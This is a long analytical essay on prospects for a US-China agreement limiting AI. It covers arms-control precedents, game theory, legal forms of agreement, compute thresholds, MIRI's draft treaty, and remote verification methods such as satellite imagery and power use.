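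The example of the legal brief and the email shows how hard it would be to police the *use* of a model. It is a weaker objection to limiting training, because a very large training run occupies thousands of physical chips for weeks. Dodge and Hochberg say that chip time can't be inspected or capped either, but their own policy requires the United States to know where chips go and who rents them, and they admit that the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help both a treaty and an embargo, but an embargo can tolerate more leaks. It still slows China if it stops most of the chips, while a single hidden cluster might defeat a cap.

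Their claim about China's motives does not fit the record well. If Beijing wanted an agreement so that it could cheat, it could have welcomed the American agenda in Geneva or Amodei's slowdown, but it did neither. It has instead proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would share technology and write common rules. Dodge and Hochberg may be right that China wants to shape those rules to its advantage, but that is different from wanting verified limits.

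Their historical cases also involve different problems. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and chose not to act, so better verification would not have saved the treaty.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a milder position, summed up in its subtitle, "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes two ways agreements fail, both of which put the countries that keep their word at a disadvantage. A party may leave openly, as Japan left the naval treaty system after all the signatories had spent a decade designing their fleets around limits on battleships. Or a party may stay and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then built an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

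R Street thinks an AI agreement could fail in both ways because AI has nothing that can be measured like a battleship's tonnage. It recommends crisis channels and discussion of shared concerns, and warns against letting finance officials turn these into binding commitments just to have something to announce at a summit. Its two cases are less alike than it suggests. Japan gave notice in 1934 and the naval limits lapsed at the end of 1936, so its rivals had two years to respond. The biological convention had no inspections, so its failure is evidence against unverified bans, and against verified ones only if R Street is right that nobody can verify limits on AI.

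### Agreements between states that don't trust each other

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, objects more generally that rivals can't achieve stability through arms control because they want different things from it. The usual reply is that they need only one interest in common. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

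Whether that holds depends on what a country expects to gain by racing alone. In a simple game, two countries each choose to race or hold back. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races scores 0. If the first to build a superior AI wins everything, the lone racer might score 4, and each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that this winner-takes-all logic prevailed among American policymakers. But if a race could end in a disaster that also harms the winner, the lone racer might score only 2. Each country then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

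Verification can change the result even when racing alone would score 4. Suppose the other country has probability *d* of catching a secret racer early enough to resume racing itself, in which case both score 1. The cheat's expected score is then 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than 3 once *d* exceeds one third. The scores are invented, but they show why an agreement need not depend on trust if each country has good enough odds of catching the other in time. Dodge, Hochberg and R Street would answer that for AI those odds are close to zero, a claim that engineers can test.

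The two governments could cooperate against some shared dangers without limiting their own programmes. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, the centre that holds the Track II dialogue with Brookings, consider preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the two governments discuss the loss of control over advanced models. It says recent incidents have made these talks urgent, but it doesn't expect them to lead to a treaty.

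Even cooperation against criminals and terrorists could become a dispute over limits. Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. According to Trivium China, roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face derive from Chinese ones, and Beijing treats this as a geopolitical asset. A serious effort to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would probably have to restrict such releases, and China would lose more from the restrictions.

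The Korea Times sets the smaller aim of letting each side see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. That could correct an exaggerated belief that the rival is racing without any precautions, but it wouldn't help much if the rival really were doing so.

### Must the parties be equals?

A common claim is that arms control works only between equals, because the stronger side won't give up its lead and the weaker side won't make its inferiority permanent. China's nuclear policy supports this. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) notes that China has repeatedly refused to join an agreement with the United States and Russia. China's stated reason is that its force is "nowhere near" theirs, according to an April 2026 report quoted in *China Will Soon Have 1,000 Nuclear Missiles*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on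 X. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival.

States of unequal strength have signed arms agreements, but unequal limits have tended to cause trouble at home for whichever side seems to have the smaller number. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads. Their 1972 Interim Agreement on strategic weapons let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missile launchers to America's 1,054, partly because the United States led in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Congress disliked the gap and asked for equal limits in future. In 1922, Japan had accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage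 allowed to Britain or the United States, and resentment of that ratio helped lead it to leave the treaty.

Equality is harder to define for AI. Hindustan Times gives an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. A freeze would keep China at one-seventh, while an equal ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to shut down six-sevenths of its capacity. A common cap on the size of any single training run would do neither, but it would probably limit American companies first and give Chinese companies time to catch up.

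In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. This would let Washington slow down without China's consent, but if Zhao is right about Chinese strategists, it would also make that consent harder to get.

Parity matters much less when an agreement contains no ceilings, because a weaker state gives up little by talking about how to prevent accidents. The same government that refused nuclear limits in April promised in Shenzhen in November to hold talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risks.

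### What arms control negotiators expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers trained as physicists, asked people who had negotiated arms control agreements about the prospects for one on AI. The title of their new post states the result: "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Liron Shapira, who interviewed the brothers for his podcast *Doom Debates*, said the post was based on interviews with "the top arms control negotiators", but he did not say how many there were or how the brothers had chosen them. The brothers' company, Gladstone AI, had four people when the State Department commissioned it in 2022 to report on the risks of AI, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The figure of more than 200 interviews sometimes cited in connection with Gladstone refers to that report, not to the new post.

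Without those details, the title can't support an estimate of how likely a treaty is. Ten negotiators who had all worked on New START would draw on much the same experience, so their agreement would count for less than ten separate opinions. Almost all American experience of negotiating arms limits also comes from talks with Moscow, since Washington and Beijing have never concluded a treaty limiting each other's arsenals. Negotiators know how long a text takes to negotiate, what delegations can trade and what senators object to, so their pessimism deserves weight on those points, but they have no special authority on whether engineers could detect a hidden training run.

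McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department before joining the National Security Council, agrees with them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he calls a deal "extremely unlikely today" but thinks Washington can make one more likely.

Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty faces two obstacles. It would need the Senate's approval, and no existing technology would let the United States confidently verify that China had stopped. He and his brother expect the politics to change only after an "AI Chernobyl", such as an incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million. They think Trump and Xi would then deal with each other directly, and that the United States should have its means of enforcement ready. The Cuban Missile Crisis is the obvious precedent, as the US-Soviet hotline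 and the test ban followed within nine months. Jiang, who proposed the red lines for military AI, likewise told Hindustan Times that concrete bilateral steps might need "some accident or crisis".

Schaefer gives a reason to doubt this. She thinks a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider open-weight releases, but that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off and not share what had happened. An agreement after a disaster would require China to be open and share that information.

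### Four forms of agreement

Harris's point about the Senate applies only to treaties, and a president has other options. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president can conclude it alone or with a simple majority in each house of Congress. A political statement creates no legal duty. Confidence-building measures overlap with these other forms, because the term describes what a step does, whatever its legal form. A hotline, for example, can be set up by a binding executive agreement, as the 1963 hotline was, or by an informal understanding.

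| Form | Speed | Durability | Consent in the United States | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Often a year or more, including ratification | Legally binding, but a party can usually withdraw after giving notice | Two-thirds of senators present | Can give inspectors binding rights for years |
| Executive agreement | Weeks or months once the text is ready | Legally binding, but easier for a later president to abandon | None, or a majority in each house | Can include the same rights, if domestic law lets the government enforce them on companies |
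| Political statement | As little as one summit | Depends on the leaders who made it | None | Usually none |
| Confidence-building measure | Can begin at once, even on one side | Depends on regular use | Usually none | Little needed, since each side can see whether calls and notices arrive |

New START is an example of a treaty working fairly well. The presidents signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011 after what Lawfare calls a lengthy ratification process. It was to last ten years, with one possible extension of five. The risk is that a signed treaty never takes effect. The presidents signed START II in 1993 and the Senate approved it in 1996, but it never came into force, which New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* blames on the Russian parliament. A numerical limit on AI training could be out of date before ratification was complete, unless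 the treaty let officials revise the number without another vote.

Ratified treaties don't always last either. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies agreement on surveillance flights in 2020, as 19FortyFive recounts. A treaty makes the most sense when both sides accept burdensome limits, need access to each other's facilities for years, and have enough support at home for the treaty to survive a change of government, but none of these conditions currently holds for AI.

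An executive agreement suits leaders who want binding terms quickly. The 1972 Interim Agreement, which capped missile launchers for five years, took effect a little over four months after it was signed, once simple majorities in Congress had approved it. So the two-thirds rule does not by itself prevent a binding limit on AI. But American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment that limits the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether a cap on a company's training runs falls under that requirement. Even if it did not, the president might need a new law to make the company obey.

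Political statements are useful when leaders share an aim but have no way to check each other. Their weakness is vagueness. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so there is no text to compare with either army's conduct. But a statement can come with strict verification if the parties want it. International inspectors closely monitored the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, even though it was politically rather than legally binding. President Trump withdrew the United States from it three years later.

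Confidence-building measures fit present conditions best, since both governments fear accidents and neither wants a cap. CNAS (2021), a security think tank in Washington, argues for them on the grounds that all countries have an interest in avoiding inadvertent war, and proposes sharing information and notifications about military AI. Such measures also let a president avoid a fight in Congress, which Lawfare gives as one reason for their popularity. They can still meet political resistance. Semafor found that American opinion on an AI channel with China did not divide neatly by party, and that even some supporters were wary of trusting Beijing.

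Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But a dialogue can easily stop. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI channel would need an explicit understanding that it stays open during disputes over other issues, though either side could still break that understanding.

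## Choosing what to limit when the technology is dual use

Governments that want more than an incident channel have to decide which part of AI to limit. They could restrict chips, large training runs, particular uses, research, or the software inside weapons, and each choice would give inspectors different evidence.

### Why some dual-use weapons were easier to limit

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, write in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control agreement covers something with at least a little civilian use. Civilian use alone therefore can't explain why some negotiations failed. Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difference between success and failure to two properties of the technology.

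They call the first *distinguishability*, which is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on how much the two differ in appearance, development and patterns of deployment, and on how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Heavy armour and large guns distinguish a battleship from a freighter, but a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines needs much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons.

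The other property, *integration*, is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines what else an inspector would learn. An inspector at a nuclear power station finds out little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory might learn about power systems and production methods used in many other products.

When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, a rival has to inspect it closely to check compliance. Close inspection exposes more sensitive information when the technology is highly integrated, meaning that it has many uses. States can often cope with one of these problems. They let inspectors into nuclear plants, which have few uses, and they checked limits on warships from a distance, since warships have many uses but are easy to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe expect most agreements to fail where both problems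 occur together, which they call the "dead zone".

To test the idea, they listed every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or a weapons platform. The list has 24 entries, but they studied 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They rated both properties in each episode, then examined the agreements that states had signed and the records of failed talks. They judged that the history strongly supports the theory in 23 episodes, moderately supports it in one, and is neutral in five. Because the same two people rated the technologies and judged the fit, the tally is less persuasive than the negotiating records behind it.

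In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviets used the same boosters and pads for spacecraft and weapons. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the late 1960s the Soviet military was moving its missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the 1970s. Better satellites and a more equal balance of forces probably helped too, but in a 1971 estimate American intelligence analysts emphasized the physical differences between missiles and space rockets.

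Over the same period, it became harder to tell civilian spacecraft from military ones. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Some scholars blame worsening relations, but the two governments signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987, which suggests that the technology mattered as well.

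The table gives the ratings for three older technologies and applies the same criteria to AI data centres, which Vaynman and Volpe do not rate.

| Technology | Can an observer tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos (long-range rockets since 1970) | Yes | Few uses, military or civilian | Numerical limits, checked by satellite and later by inspectors too |
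| Chemical plants | No | Few military uses, many civilian ones | A ban with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Few military uses, many civilian ones | A ban without inspections |
| AI data centres | No, and a tenant can switch uses by loading different software | Many uses of both kinds | No limits |

Chemical plants and biotechnology have the same ratings on both properties, yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone. The properties therefore can't fully explain why the chemical weapons ban has inspectors and the biological weapons ban does not. Quantity may be part of the answer, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, while a small culture of bacteria can grow into a stockpile. If so, the most promising thing to limit in AI is whatever developers need in large quantities.

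Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because the signs of military use are hidden in code that no state will want to show. They suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities, but accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast goes well beyond their data. Only five of the 29 episodes fall in the dead zone. One of those, biotechnology, produced an agreement, and for another, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at one. They also excluded means of production, technologies that only improve other weapons, and components such as microprocessors. Those rules would exclude AI chips and probably training runs.

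States can make a technology easier to distinguish from similar ones. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, prohibited the parties from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. Two governments could likewise agree to keep AI chips and other computers in separate buildings.

### What an inspector could observe

| Object of the limit | What an inspector could observe | Legitimate activity that looks the same |
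|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, type, serial numbers, sales and transfers | Any commercial use of the same chips |
| Large training runs | Thousands of linked chips working for days or weeks, and with access, the code and data | Serving customers, or training a permitted model |
| Deployed uses | The effects, and the operator's logs if the operator shares them | The same model doing a harmless task |
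| Research | Papers, job changes, interviews with researchers | Work on medicine or industry that uses similar methods |
| Software in weapons | The hardware, and whatever code the owner reveals | The same weapon under human control |

Chips are the easiest of these to count because so few companies make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. China's growing domestic supply chain makes counting harder. Existing chips are harder to find than new ones. The researchers think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips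 and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

Even a complete inventory of chips does not show how they are used, so a limit on training runs comes closer to what worries governments. Training runs also leave some physical evidence. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model exchange far more data than chips that are running a finished one (inference), so an inspector could learn something from the cables and network traffic. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it according to the results, because much of the training run then consists of inference.

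Evidence of deployed uses often comes from the victim. A government can see that a cyberattack has shut down a hospital and may be able to trace it, but it can't see the attacks that a rival's model is capable of and hasn't yet carried out. Dodge and Hochberg's example of one model that drafts both legal briefs and fraudulent emails applies directly here.

Research leaves the least physical evidence, but it depends on people whom inspectors can interview. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. It is difficult to decide which of their projects a ban should cover. Suppose a team finds a way to train a model for reading X-rays with half the computation. If the same method works on general models, the team has done what a research ban was meant to prevent, perhaps without intending to.

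### Software in weapons

Suppose two governments signed a treaty requiring that a human be involved in military decisions, as Bessent described after Shenzhen. An inspector would face the problem Kahl described of telling a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Even if the inspector judged correctly, an overnight software update could then give a program control of firing.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives three reasons why governments often dismiss such inspections as impractical. First, the code is long and complex, and machine learning produces programs that even talented engineers can't decipher. Second, AI programs run invisibly, and no standard set of parts reveals their presence. Third, states guard this software closely because they are competing with each other, and an enemy who learned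 how a drone recognises a target would also find it easier to fool.

Inspectors who must rule out any hidden AI seem to need all of the code, which no military will hand over. Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts that matter. A drone has subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing. Its owner could keep most of them secret and open only the firing subsystem to inspectors, who would trace where its commands come from. If a command could come from a secret part of the drone, they would assume that an AI might have sent it. The drone would pass if commands could come only from a human operator, through parts that the inspectors had examined.

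This would reduce what the host has to reveal, but many weapons would probably need a redesign. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system secret, so an honest state would fail the inspection if firing commands pass through that system. Someone would also have to check that nobody changed the code later, and he suggests using digital fingerprints of the approved version to do so. Inspecting the drone also reveals little about its operator. Sun's observation that the human in charge often gives only formal assent also applies to an operator who approves every target a program recommends. Mittelsteadt presents his ideas as a starting point for engineers to test, and for now a limit on weapon software would depend mostly on trust.

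### How much computation a limit covers

A limit on training needs a number. The earlier estimate that 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days depends on how busy the chips are. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the estimate assumes 40% of that rate:

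10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, can only estimate a range for the total compute. At 20% utilisation the total is about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60% it is about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A developer accused of exceeding a limit of 10²⁵ could claim that the chips had often been idle.

A more serious problem is that the number is a proxy for what the finished model can do, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year as researchers find better ways to train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

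That range greatly affects how long a treaty's limit would work. Suppose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is meant to prevent anyone from building a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. If the compute required falls threefold a year, developers could build the model within the limit after about two years, or after about seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year. After nearly six years at the slower rate, or about nineteen months at the faster one, they could train it on 16 chips in thirty days.

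A limit on the size of training runs might slow the decline in the computation needed to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, a developer confined to small runs would gain less from new methods and find them harder to discover. But the evidence is thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress directly by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation, but the data were too sparse to show whether the rate depends on scale.

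*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to expect small developers to catch up eventually. It compares a developer who spends a constant $1,000 on training with one whose computation grows 3.6-fold a year. The gap between their models' prediction errors grows at first, then shrinks, because each further increase in computation helps the leader less. Under one older formula relating computation to error, the gap starts to shrink only after about ten years. A treaty that stopped the largest training runs from growing would presumably make it shrink sooner. But prediction error is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and a small difference in error could still matter a lot in a cyberattack.

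A training limit also doesn't cover computation that comes after training. A developer can get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, trying several approaches and checking the results. This extra work doesn't change the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so it doesn't count toward the limit. A company could train a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP, then run it on 10,000 chips for a month and use ten times as much computation on inference as it had on training, without breaking the rule. It could also have the model write and check practice problems for its successor. Unless the treaty counted that work as training, the successor's official total would leave out much of the computation used to develop it.

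### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed attempt to turn these choices into treaty language is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted in November 2025. The Institute's researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Readers who doubt that danger will find the draft's burdens hard to justify, but its clauses show what a strict limit would involve.

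The draft's main limits depend on the size of a training run. The table shows how long the 10,000-chip cluster in the calculation above and 16 H100s, the largest group of chips an owner could keep without declaring it, would each take to reach each limit. The times for 16 chips use the draft's more favourable assumptions of 50% utilisation and faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

| Total computation | Rule above this level | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
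|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | The developer must declare the run in advance and obtain approval | 42 minutes | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | A ban on further training of an existing model | 7 hours | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on any training run | 3 days | 2 years |

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an official list. Owners of larger groups of chips would have 120 days to move them into declared facilities. The draft would also ban designing more efficient AI chips and research that makes general models more capable or cheaper to train.

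The draft's ban on training starts below the scale developers had already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the parties scrapped dozens of large warships. But nobody can scrap a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the draft lets people keep running existing models and restricts only further training.

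The table shows a gap in that restriction. Sixteen undeclared chips would need two years to reach the computing limit set by the general ban, a delay the draft treats as a safeguard, but only about ten weeks to reach the lower limit on further training. Someone could download a model and train it past that lower limit using hardware that no inspector is required to see. The draft allows officials to reduce the permitted number of chips to eight, but that would only double the ten weeks to about twenty.

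#### Exemptions

Officials could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they consider safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Research on specific applications would remain unrestricted. These exemptions would preserve much of AI's civilian value but bring back the dual-use problem that a simple FLOP limit avoids. A system that recognises pedestrians for a car could help a drone find people, and a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic could help someone looking for poisons. Inspectors would have to judge what a model could be used for, which is harder than adding up its FLOP.

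Military and intelligence data centres could receive lighter physical inspection, with more reliance on automated methods. Some concession of this kind is probably unavoidable, since no intelligence agency will give foreign inspectors free access. But lighter inspection would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might regard the arrangement as unfair.

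#### Institutions

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would have created a global agency with a council of 15 states that could make most decisions by majority vote. The November draft instead gives control to a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections.

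The change fits the distribution of power, but it makes the agreement more fragile. If new training methods made a threshold too high, the director-general could lower it at once, but only for thirty days. After that, either government could restore the old number by withholding its consent. The change also makes declared training runs less confidential. Under the earlier text, the agency would have kept them confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the technical body would share information about them with both governments. A company that declared a run would have to assume that its main foreign rival's government would learn about it.

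#### Borrowed clauses

Much of the draft has a precedent. The preamble follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the short-notice inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. For restrictions on research, the draft cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default even when a private citizen produced it. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled, and AI research is far more widespread than nuclear physics was in 1946.

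The precedent for a numerical cap is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It took effect only in 1990, after the parties agreed on better ways to measure an explosion. Unlike a kiloton's damage, the capability of a model trained with a given number of FLOP increases each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that states can adopt such clauses, not that the clauses will work for AI.

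#### Objections

Scher and his co-authors address the objection that a research ban threatens scientific freedom. They reply that without one, better methods would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and governments would then have to monitor those. They add that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven on its own. This is a strong argument that a cap on computation can't last alone, but it doesn't show that anyone could enforce the research ban, and a discovery is much easier to hide than a data centre.

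Others fear that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The draft's defenders respond that an uncontrolled race would concentrate more power, perhaps in the hands of ten or fewer people. Only people who already expect superintelligence soon will find that comparison persuasive.

Another risk is *breakout*, a move from compliance to a prohibited capability before others can respond. Because the draft would leave the chips intact, a government that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run the same day. With 10,000 chips, the run would pass the limit in three days. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the warning to a decade or more, but it would also end the civilian uses the draft tries to protect. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

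The draft also depends on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could not do much to create superintelligence. Models have improved considerably since then. If a model can do a large part of AI research itself, running it becomes dangerous too, and the Institute's researchers agree that governments would then need more invasive controls.

### What older regimes show about scope

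*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements that cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. States had concluded all five, so the comparison shows what happened to different kinds of limits after they were agreed, but it can't show which proposals were too broad to negotiate.

The nuclear regime succeeds partly because it permits many civilian uses of the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits most of its members from acquiring weapons, but they may enrich uranium and run reactors if they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors can concentrate on a few materials that every bomb needs. Even so, they can miss what a state doesn't declare. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

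The conventions on chemical and biological weapons prohibit whole categories of weapons while permitting peaceful work with the same substances. Such a ban doesn't go out of date when someone invents a new poison, but inspectors have to establish what a substance is for. The chemical convention gives them a chance to do so because members can't refuse a short-notice inspection. The biological convention has no inspectors, and negotiators later failed to add a verification system. The Soviet biological weapons programme that R Street cites employed more than 50,000 people and became known only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

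Export controls work from lists. A customs officer can compare a shipment with a list far more easily than guess a buyer's intentions. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree each year on which weapons and dual-use goods they should control. But every change needs unanimous consent, and the group has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates, so other members have imposed separate controls.

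An AI agreement would need some of the breadth of the weapons conventions and the precision of a list. The Institute's draft combines the two by banning superintelligence in general terms and legally presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits is an attempt to build it. Inspectors would only have to prove that a training run exceeded the limits without approval, not what the developer intended.

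The numbers would still go out of date, and the two vetoes could produce the same deadlock as in Wassenaar. Negotiators could instead write a schedule into the text that cuts the limit to a third each year unless both governments agree to stop it. A veto would then keep the limit falling instead of freezing it. But a ban that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which 16 chips can perform in nine days. Inspectors who had started with a few hundred large data centres would have to look for violations in ordinary university laboratories.

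## Monitoring without entering the other country

A government can start checking a rival's AI programme without asking permission, using its own intelligence services and public sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Five need no consent from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more, inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, need the host's permission. The other two, tracking chips' locations and having chips report forbidden uses, work only if manufacturers build the features into the hardware.

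Wasil and colleagues call the first group national technical means, but in arms control the term usually covers only remote collection. The difference could matter in a dispute because a treaty that protects a state's satellites doesn't necessarily protect its informants.

These methods reveal more about compliance with some commitments than others. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. No satellite can show whether an officer or a program approved a strike. Limits on chips and training runs are easier for intelligence services to monitor.

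### Buildings, heat and electricity

In satellite photographs, the clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how this equipment becomes less distinctive at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers is worth investigating. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

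The estimate that satellites can find sites down to about 10,000 chips rests on a single study. Its image-classification program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better.

Infrared images can show that a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range because its chips run day and night. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may confuse either with another industrial building. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from public sources, says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies sometimes keep their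 rental deals secret, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images.

A state could also hide a site underground, under water or inside a building that seems to have another purpose. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites could probably track the construction of a large undersea site but would have much more trouble finding it once it was finished. A disguised industrial building might be easy to build unnoticed but somewhat easier to detect once it was operating. Analysts therefore need old images as well as new ones, including some from before the agreement.

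Electricity use gives another estimate of size. An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples draws

10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14,000 kW = 14 MW.

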